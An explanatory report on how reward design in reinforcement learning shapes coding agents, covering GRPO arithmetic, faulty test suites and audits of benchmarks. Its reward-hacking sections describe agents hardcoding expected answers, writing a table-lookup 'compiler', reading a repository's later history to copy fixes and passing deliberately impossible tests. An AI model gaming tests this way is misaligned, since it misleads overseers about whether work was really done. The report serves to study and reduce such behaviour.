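# How reward design shapes the behaviour, style and variety of coding agents

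## How coding agents are trained on test results

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands that let it work through a programming task over many steps. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and code from very large collections of both. They then train it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Programming suits reinforcement learning because software often comes with a test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code does what it should. A training program can easily run these tests on the model's code and use the outcome as the reward.

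The reward designer decides how much the tests cover, whether passing only some of them earns partial credit, and whether to penalise long attempts or ugly code. Each choice affects how the trained agent works, what its programs look like and how much they differ from one another. All these variations use the same basic training loop, which is easiest to follow on a single bug.

### One bug fix, from issue to reward

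Suppose users of a Python library reported that its configuration reader crashed on an empty file, and the maintainers fixed the crash and wrote tests along with the fix. The bug can then be used as a training task. The training program starts a container (an isolated copy of a computer) that holds the library as it was before the fix, and gives the agent the text of the bug report, or issue. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes this setup for an openly released coding agent. That agent had four tools: one for running shell commands, one for searching text, one for viewing and editing files, and one for submitting the finished work.

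With these tools the agent might search for the reader's name, open the file, write a short script that reproduces the crash, add a check for empty files, run the script again and submit. This report calls one complete try, from prompt to submitted code, an attempt; many papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory". The model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. For a language model, the rule is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Because the policy samples from that distribution, eight runs on the same issue produce eight different attempts.

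In older reinforcement learning on language models, the model emitted one response and the episode ended. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single-step decision problem. An agent, by contrast, acts over many steps. Its actions change the environment, and it observes only part of the result, such as the output of a command rather than the whole state of the project.

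After the agent submits its attempt, a program called the verifier decides whether it succeeded. Together AI's verifier ran a selection of tests, some of which had failed before the maintainers' fix and should now pass, while others had passed before and should still pass. The reward was 1 if all of them passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. The official evaluation on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, allows thirty minutes, so a correct patch to a project with slow tests could in principle receive a reward of 0 in training and still count as solved in evaluation. Together AI accepted the shorter limit for speed. Each round of training ran 512 containers at once, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, and the whole run took six days on 64 graphics processors. Over 200 rounds, the share of issues that the agent solved in a single attempt rose from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench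 Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark.

Each attempt may contain dozens of steps but receives only one reward, so a reward of 1 reinforces everything the policy wrote along the way, sensible or not. The training program excludes command output and other text from the environment, since the policy did not write it. At Together AI, some agents found a correct patch within the first ten steps and then edited files at random. The tests still passed, so training on these attempts reinforced the random editing until performance collapsed. Together AI then dropped from the update every attempt that hit a limit on time, steps or text length, so that training could reinforce only attempts the agent had deliberately submitted.

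### Verifiable rewards and the reference model

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the usual name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers had earlier taken their rewards mostly from a second model, which they trained to predict human preferences. RLVR keeps the same objective and puts an automatic check in the second model's place. The policy $\pi_\theta$ should maximise, on average over tasks $x$ and outputs $y$,

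$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right],$$

where $v$ is the verifier's reward. *Tulu 3* applied this to mathematics and to instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, but unit tests fit the same slot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts it as the main advantage of RLVR that there is no learned reward model to fool, which leaves only outputs that pass the check without being correct. For software that is a large exception, and the list is one item short, because tests can also reject correct code.

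The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from the start of reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for each output divided by the reference model's. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two ways of fixing a bug. If training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and the penalty is that value multiplied by the coefficient β. If the policy stays at 50% and 50%, the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore depends on how the policy divides its probability among correct solutions, but it pulls the policy toward the reference model's distribution, whether or not that distribution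 is varied.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, kept the penalty in its training objective that holds the model close to its starting point, while Together AI removed it so that the model could move further away.

### From eight rewards to one update

A reward of 1 is hard to use by itself. It may mark a difficult bug that almost every attempt gets wrong, or a trivial one that every attempt gets right. What the update needs is the advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt scored than some baseline. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, does without a critic and compares each attempt with others at the same task. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the formula as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives it is, with the letters changed,

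$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at fixing the empty-file bug pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for each passing attempt and 0.0625 for each failing one, for a total of 1.5. The standard deviation is therefore √(1.5/8), or about 0.433. A passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and a failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Programs that divide by seven instead of eight get about +1.62 and −0.54.

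The same arithmetic for other results shows how the size of the update depends on the difficulty of the task:

| Attempts that pass, of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard task is strongly reinforced, and a single failure on an easy task is discouraged just as strongly. When all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group provides no training signal about the task, and only a KL penalty, if the objective has one, still changes the model. In practice, Together AI tried two other collections of tasks and saw little improvement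 on them, often with a high share of groups in which every attempt failed.

The training program uses the advantages to adjust the model's weights, making tokens from passing attempts more probable and tokens from failing attempts less probable. To limit each adjustment, GRPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A$. Here $A$ is the attempt's advantage, and $\rho$ is the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the attempt was sampled. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a passing attempt beyond 1.2 times its earlier value does not increase the objective further. Together AI raised this upper limit to encourage exploration.

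It also calculated the advantage differently, comparing each attempt with the average of the other seven and leaving out the division by the standard deviation. In the worked example, a pass would then have an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a failure 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. The signs are the same and unanimous groups still give zero, but the relative weight of easy and hard tasks changes.

### Counting successes over several attempts

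Researchers report the results of such training as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that presented OpenAI's Codex model, took the measure over from earlier work and supplied an unbiased way of estimating it. Sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that pass, and compute for each problem

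$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. For the bug with two passes in eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The tempting shortcut of 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased, and they drew 200 samples per problem to keep the estimate steady.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be wide. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem and 71.0% with sixteen. Some of that gap comes from variety. Chen and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, gave the best results when k was large, which they attributed to the greater diversity of the samples. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2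 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. But variety raises pass@k only when it turns a failure into a success, so a policy that writes the same correct program every time has a perfect score at every k.

### What the reward leaves open

Of the two attempts that passed, one might add a two-line check for empty files. The other might wrap the whole reader in an error handler that returns an empty configuration whenever anything goes wrong, which stops the crash but also hides every other fault in the file. If the tests cover only the reported bug, both receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that the RLVR objective gives the same score to a policy that always writes one correct solution and a policy that spreads its probability over all of them. A pass or fail reward doesn't rank passing programs, so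 something else must determine which of them the model learns to write.

An additional test with a malformed file would distinguish the two patches, because the second would fail it. An extra reward term for brevity or quality might also distinguish them. Otherwise, how much each kind of fix is reinforced depends on how often the policy already produced it. If it wrote error handlers five times as often as checks, and both pass, error handlers receive about five times as many upward pushes. Training of this kind could plausibly leave a model with a few formulaic solutions, and Lochab and colleagues argue that it does. However, their experiments use mathematics problems and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a setting very different from an agent working in a software repository.

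### From CodeRL to the agents of 2026

Reinforcement learning on program execution predates current coding agents. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites work from 2017 and 2018 that used it, though only for small, application-specific languages. The CodeRL system used a pretrained language model as the policy and trained it to write ordinary Python. The reward was −1.0 for code that did not compile, −0.6 for code that crashed, −0.3 for code that failed a test and +1.0 for code that passed every test. A critic network spread this signal over the individual tokens. On APPS, a benchmark that includes competition problems, the model solved a little over 2% of problems with one sample each and over 20% with a thousand.

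Interest grew sharply once reasoning models appeared. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, dates their popularity to OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with details of an RLVR recipe. For code, that line of work relied on competition problems, which are self-contained and easy to run, unlike real repositories. Wei and colleagues avoided running repositories during training. They used no tests and instead rewarded the model for how closely the text of its patch matched the patch that the maintainers had merged. Their model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE solved 42.2% a few months later, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Wei and colleagues generated 500 patches per issue and submitted the one that ranked highest, whereas Together AI's figure for DeepSWE is the average of single attempts. When Together AI also selected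 among sixteen attempts, DeepSWE reached 59%.

In 2026 companies apply the method to much larger models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 on the open model Kimi K2.5. According to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor first continued pretraining the model on data weighted toward code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its product. In September, Cognition released SWE-2, which it trained from the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

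Developers differ greatly in how much they disclose about the reward. Wei and colleagues published their formula and code, and Together AI released its data, code and training logs, so other researchers can rerun either experiment with a different reward. Cursor published a report on the full training process of Composer 2. It used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that model's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *SWE-2*, says that SWE-2 was trained with reinforcement learning and that its weights have not been released, but this third-party listing is poor evidence of what Cognition may have published elsewhere. Information about rewards is scattered even in the research literature. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than fifty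 papers from 2018 to 2025, found that earlier surveys had treated reward functions as secondary implementation details, and proposed a standard for reporting them.

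## Checking what the tests accept

Reinforcement learning relies entirely on the verifier to judge each attempt. A verifier can pass wrong code (a false accept), which training then reinforces, or fail correct code (a false reject), which training then makes less likely.

### How each error changes the update

Suppose that, of eight attempts to fix the configuration reader that crashed on an empty file, two add a proper check, two use the catch-all error handler, and four do not stop the crash. If the tests cover only the empty file, the attempts with checks and those with error handlers all have an advantage of +1.00, so training pushes the policy equally strongly toward both. Adding the test on a malformed file raises the advantage to +1.73 for the checks and lowers it to −0.58 for the error handlers.

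Now suppose that the tests are too strict. According to the bug report, an empty file should give an empty configuration. Four of eight attempts do this. Three return an empty Python dictionary, and one returns an empty instance of the library's own settings class, which the rest of the library handles equally well. The maintainers happened to use a dictionary, and their test checks for exactly that type. The three attempts that return a dictionary pass and get an advantage of +1.29. The fourth correct attempt gets −0.77, the same as the four that still crash.

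Maintainers usually write such tests knowing the finished fix, so the tests can easily require details of it that no user cares about. An agent that writes what the maintainers would have written passes more often than one that solves the problem differently. If trained agents converge on a few conventional patterns, over-strict tests could be part of the reason, separate from any effect of the pass-or-fail reward itself.

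### An audit of public training tasks

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the data company Snowflake, looked for both errors in three public collections of training tasks: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Each task consists of an issue, a set of tests and a reference patch (often called the gold patch), the fix that the task's makers treat as correct. The makers of such collections normally check that the tests fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterwards. Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 met this condition.

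That check covers only two versions of the code, not the other patches an agent might write. Liu and colleagues therefore gave an auditing agent, built on Qwen3.8-27B, each task's issue, tests and reference patch, along with a command line, and had it write new patches. Some were wrong but plausible, like those a solver might write from the issue alone. Others were correct but differed from the reference. The agent scored them with the same program that computes the reward in training. It found that the tests gave full reward to a wrong patch on 5,351 tasks (30.0%) and were too restrictive on another 3,143 (17.6%).

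Some of the loose suites accept patches that barely address the issue. One issue asked a library to follow Python in renaming a class from EnumMeta to EnumType. A one-line patch that made the new name an alias, without renaming anything, passed all twenty tests. Another issue reported that the image library Pillow crashed when inverting black-and-white images. The only test that decided the reward called the function and ignored its output, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Liu and colleagues also describe a test that made the opposite error and rejected a working fix. The issue was that a command-line tool's help text omitted an option. The auditing agent added the option to the text that the tool prints, which fixed the reported fault, but it scored zero because the test also required the function to return the text.

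The faults differ across the three collections. Scale-SWE had the largest share of loose suites, 35.5%, although its makers had a model write each issue from the tests so that the two would agree. This ensures that the issue mentions whatever the tests check, but a patch that ignores half the issue may still pass. In SWE-rebench, over-strict suites slightly outnumbered loose ones. Liu and colleagues note that earlier quality filters checked almost entirely for over-strict tests, because a reader can spot these from the issue, the tests and the reference patch, whereas finding a loose suite requires running a wrong patch.

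The 30% figure is somewhat uncertain. A model decided which patches were wrong, and nobody independently reran its work. A second agent, assigned to strengthen the 5,351 loose suites, judged that 281 of them were not weak. On the other hand, failing to find a wrong patch that passes doesn't prove that none exists.

### What agents were actually rewarded for

A loose test suite does harm only if the agent writes a wrong patch that the suite accepts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then ran each passing patch beside the reference to see whether the two behaved differently. To see whether wrong patches also pass in practice, Rajan looked for wrong fixes among patches that had passed their tests in three public training sets.

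| Measure | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference, Claude Sonnet 4 attacking | 49 tasks | 22.4% |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacking | 49 tasks | 57.8% |
| Passing patches judged to be wrong fixes, SWE-smith | 873 patches | 6.9% |
| The same, R2E-Gym | 485 patches | 5.4% |
| The same, Open-SWE-Traces | 384 patches | 2.3% |

The attack rates are high partly because they count any difference in behaviour. With the stronger attacker, 21.8% of tasks showed a difference on an input that the issue describes. The rates for real training data are much lower, but the wrong fixes found there are not trivial. One rewarded patch removed a login service's checks for an encrypted connection, and another contained a special case for the test's exact input. Models made all these judgements, and a second model's review is consistent with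 a SWE-smith rate anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%.

So most passing patches in these sets were probably sound, even if many of the suites would have accepted something worse. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer who filters a fixed set of attempts once. But reinforcement learning samples again after every update, so a wrong patch that passes in 5% of attempts early in training may become more common later.

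### Training on better tests

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the errors affect the trained model. They ran two comparisons with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and scored the results on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, none of them used for training.

The first compared 7,500 tasks that survived the audit with 7,500 that had passed only the standard check, drawn from the three collections in the same proportions. Training on the audited tasks gave higher scores at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points according to Snowflake's summary. The comparison probably overstates what filtering adds to an ordinary collection, because the audit had rejected all but 657 of the control tasks, whereas 42% of an unfiltered pool would have been sound.

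The second comparison is cleaner because the tasks were identical in both training runs. Liu and colleagues took 4,889 tasks with loose tests, had an agent strengthen the tests, and trained a model once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of the benchmark after 200 steps. With the original tests, it never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The 3.6-point difference is about 17 problems. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run per condition, so luck may account for part of the difference, but the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint.

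The run with stronger tests also looked worse during training. By step 250 the model had solved 29.0% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, against 40.9% with the original tests, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong run. The difference reflects what the two models had learned as well as how the tests scored them, because they had learned from different rewards for 250 steps. The paper's appendix explains this, but Snowflake's summary describes the difference as mastery that was never real.

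The full-scale results are mixed. The same model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on unaudited R2E-Gym tasks and 65.0% after training on the 7,500 audited ones. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it scored 38.3% both times. On the second version, its score fell from 60.5% to 59.7% overall but rose from 64.8% to 68.1% on the Python problems. The two runs differed in several settings besides the data. Rajan also cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points. Short exercises may leave less room for a program that passes without being right. On repository tasks, better tests appear to raise scores by a few points, but the evidence comes from one research group.

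### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are evaluation sets, so an error in their tests distorts a model's score but doesn't change its weights. But their makers built them from real repositories in much the same way as the training collections, and OpenAI found similar faults in both benchmarks during 2026.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop using SWE-bench Verified, which it considered increasingly contaminated (models had been trained on its problems), and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Rajan reports that the accompanying audit found tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated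 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and found tests that require the exact class names the maintainers had chosen.

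These audits found mainly false rejects, while Liu and colleagues found more false accepts. Much of the difference may come from where they looked. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks for their difficulty, and a search that starts from failed solutions will find correct code that the tests rejected. False accepts are among the solutions that passed, which people have less reason to check. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro have since spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to pass the tests with wrong patches on 100 tasks from the repaired version and succeeded on 23.

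### Reward hacking

A false accept may be an accident, where the agent misses a case that the tests don't cover either. In reward hacking, the agent earns the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure, for instance by storing the expected answers in its program or altering the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" only for training, where a model can settle on an unintended solution because that solution is rewarded. It calls the same behaviour "cheating" when a finished model does it in an evaluation. The benchmarks below all examine finished models, and most use "reward hacking" for both.

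Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. Zhao and colleagues then applied held-out tests, which the agents had never seen and which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, and a held-out test would do all three in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

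$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 points. In the experiments, nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size only weakly predicts the gap in any single run (R² = 0.21). One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

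That compiler is plainly reward hacking, but much of the rest may not be. Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as hacking, but an honest attempt also produces a gap if the program's features fail to work together. SpecBench reliably measures how far a visible test suite overstates a program's quality, which is more useful to a reward designer than a measure of hacking.

### Why held-out tests worked in one study and not in another

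Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, also used held-out tests and found that they added little. They took 154 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. For each problem, they hid a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and let the agent read and edit the rest. Claude Code wrote three programs that passed every visible and hidden case with a rule of thumb that worked only because the test cases were poorly distributed. Some genuine attempts failed a hidden case because they were slow or missed an unusual input. Language models that read the submitted code were much better than the hidden tests at identifying clear cases of hacking.

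The two studies used different kinds of hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew the hidden cases at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so the hidden cases shared any weakness in the visible ones. Such tests catch a program that memorises particular answers, but not one that exploits a pattern in the whole pool. Zhao and colleagues wrote hidden tests that require the features to work together. They also needed less from their tests, because a gap in pass rates can show that a suite is too weak without settling whether any one program was dishonest, which was the question Gabor and colleagues had to answer.

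*EvilGenie* also reports that three commercial agents hardcoded answers more often when the tests were faulty. Nine problems had faulty tests, in most cases because the tests accepted only one of many valid answers. One problem asks for a pair of numbers with a certain property. When the input is 1, any pair of the form (A, 1) is valid, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1). The agents hardcoded answers on two, three and four of the nine faulty problems, but none did so on more than 2.1% of the 145 sound ones. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because copying the expected answer may be the only way to pass tests that reject valid answers.

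*ImpossibleBench* deliberately alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. It tells the agent to follow the text, so any pass violates the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which *ImpossibleBench* had changed one expected value, but only 2.9% of the contest problems changed the same way. More capable models generally cheated more, whereas in SpecBench the weaker models had larger gaps. A weak model can fail held-out tests because it lacks skill, but passing an impossible test requires finding a way around it, which stronger models do better.

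### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

The most quoted evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that allowed both an honest solution and a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Both models have the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

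The difference is large, but it has at least two possible causes. R1-Zero received a great deal of reinforcement learning, and it also went without the worked examples that may have taught V3 to do jobs properly. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational for this reason, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it suggestive evidence from one model family. The breakdown by type of job is even weaker evidence. Each type had ten instances of six steps, so a single shortcut would give a rate of 1.7%, and the 0.4% to 0.8% reported for V3 cannot be simple proportions.

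Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to a before-and-after measurement. They tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, mostly with reinforcement learning. The second model exploited flawed tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, and the increase was greatest in coding. Between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the full reasoning model, the rate rose by 56%, far less than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the rest of the training process matters a great deal. Some of the earlier models also got stuck in the more complicated tasks before they had a chance to cheat.

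The training logs of Liu and colleagues give more direct evidence about a single shortcut. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the containers still held each repository's later history, which included the fix. The model looked there in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and 99% at step 200. This shows that reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit the verifier rewards, but not whether the model would then cheat in other settings.

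EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had the opposite experience. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and trained Qwen 3 models on them, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts whose bugs the weak tests missed. The group then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. Without a prompt to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

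How often a policy uses a shortcut at the start of training probably explains part of the contrast, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. If 5% of attempts use a shortcut, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). At 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred does. A rare exploit can still become dominant after the policy first samples it, but the training run may end before that first sample.

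### Reducing reward hacking during training

The simplest remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Liu and colleagues deleted the later history from every container and blocked access to the network. In a trial on SWE-bench Pro, an agent without these restrictions took a shortcut in 19 of 60 attempts and solved 65% of the tasks. With the restrictions, it took no shortcuts and solved 50%. Thaman tightened the checks and limited the files that agents could read, and the average rate of exploits across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in the share of tasks solved. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered performance on the ordinary tasks, because agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance, but it stopped only the cheating that involved editing the tests.

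Instructions also help. On one set of impossible contest problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. But that experiment involved no training, and during reinforcement learning any attempt that ignores the instruction and passes the tests is still rewarded.

A designer can also have a monitor, such as a second model, flag suspicious attempts. If flagged attempts get a reward of 0, training discourages the tricks. If they are dropped from the update instead, training neither encourages nor discourages the tricks. The safer choice depends on the monitor's accuracy, because wrongly flagging a correct program creates a new false reject, and giving that program a reward of 0 discourages correct code.

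### Auditing a test suite before training

A reward designer can look for all these faults before training, starting by running wrong patches against the tests to confirm that they all fail. For the configuration reader, these might include the untouched code, a catch-all error handler and a patch that recognises only the file name in the test. The designer should also check that each patch really is wrong, because Rajan found that an attacker that hadn't seen the reference patch reproduced it in 31% of its supposed exploits. The strength of the attacker matters too, since the rates on the same 49 tasks were 22.4% and 57.8%.

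Correct patches that differ from the reference should all pass the tests, and ideally several people or models should write them. When one fails, the designer has to decide whether the test or the issue is at fault. Liu and colleagues describe an issue in which a program deleted existing files if a user's script failed. Two of the three tests covered deletion after a different kind of error, so a patch that did exactly what the issue said received no reward. Handling that error too was a reasonable requirement, and the auditing agent added it to the issue. If a test requires a detail specific to the maintainers' implementation, the test should change.

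New tests need to be checked just as old ones do. Of 105 repair tests written by a language model that Rajan could check, 65 failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected the accepted fix. Asking another model whether a test blocks a given wrong patch can't replace running the test. Of 61 such claims that Rajan could check by running the tests, 30 were false.

Some tests should stay out of the reward, and *SpecBench* suggests choosing ones that combine features. For the configuration reader, such a test might load an empty file from inside another file while a command-line option overrides a setting. If the pass rate rises on the training tests but not on these held-out tests, the policy is learning to pass the training tests rather than to do the task.

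Finally, someone should read a sample of passing attempts, since prepared patches and held-out tests catch only the faults their authors thought of. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the deletion of repository history had silently failed, and a check revealed this only after 240 training steps. The reading also has to continue during training. In the run where agents learned to look up the fix, a sample of twenty passing attempts might have contained one example of the habit at step 10, but almost all twenty would have shown it at step 200.

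## Choosing between pass or fail, partial credit and learned scores

A test suite produces one result per test, but the training program needs a single number. A pass or fail reward is easy to interpret because, unless the tests accept a wrong solution, an attempt earns it only by finishing the job. However, it scores every failure 0, so an attempt that fixes four of five faults gets the same reward as one that deletes the file.

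If a policy solves an issue in 30% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). This rises to 66% at a success rate of 5%, and to 92% at 1%. The model learns nothing from these groups, although the developer has paid for eight long attempts in each. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on repository issues with a pass or fail reward and found that only 47.9% of groups gave any signal.

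### Counting the tests that pass

Partial credit is the obvious remedy, but rewarding the share of tests passed gives an agent most of the reward for an empty patch, because most tests in a repository check features that already work. Suppose an issue comes with 100 tests, of which 95 pass before the agent changes anything. An empty patch scores 0.95, a patch that fixes three of the five failures scores 0.98, and a complete fix scores 1, only 0.05 more than the empty patch.

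GRPO enlarges such small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If seven attempts score 0.95 and one scores 0.98, the mean is 0.95375 and the standard deviation is about 0.0099. The better patch gets an advantage of 0.02625/0.0099, or +2.65, and the others get −0.38. A pass or fail reward gives the same advantages when one attempt in eight solves the issue. The leave-one-out comparison that Together AI used doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would give the better patch only +0.03.

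The enlargement helps if the higher score reflects real progress, which it may not. If one of the seven other attempts fixes all five failures but breaks ten tests that used to pass, it passes 90 tests, fewer than an empty patch. GRPO then gives it −2.32, the attempt with three fixes +1.59, and each of the six that changed nothing +0.12. Training therefore discourages the only attempt that fixed every failure and slightly encourages doing nothing.

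Xu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When they scored a large set of patches by pass rate, the penalty for breaking existing features was on average 3.71 times as large as the reward for making progress. Their model trained on the raw pass rate soon did worse on SWE-bench Verified than before training, and they stopped the run at step 50. Around that point, patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of all positive advantage. The run used the leave-one-out comparison, so GRPO's division can't have caused the collapse.

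Partial credit does less damage on contest problems, which have no existing features to break. For *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with partial credit and with pass or fail, keeping everything else constant. In their main comparison, partial credit raised scores faster at first, but after 768 steps its pass@1 score was 40.9%, against 40.6% for pass or fail. Its pass@16 score was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four combinations of model and algorithm. The early lead was much weaker with a leave-one-out baseline, and Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division had produced it. Giving harder tests more weight made no clear difference, and neither did switching from partial credit to pass or fail a third of the way through training.

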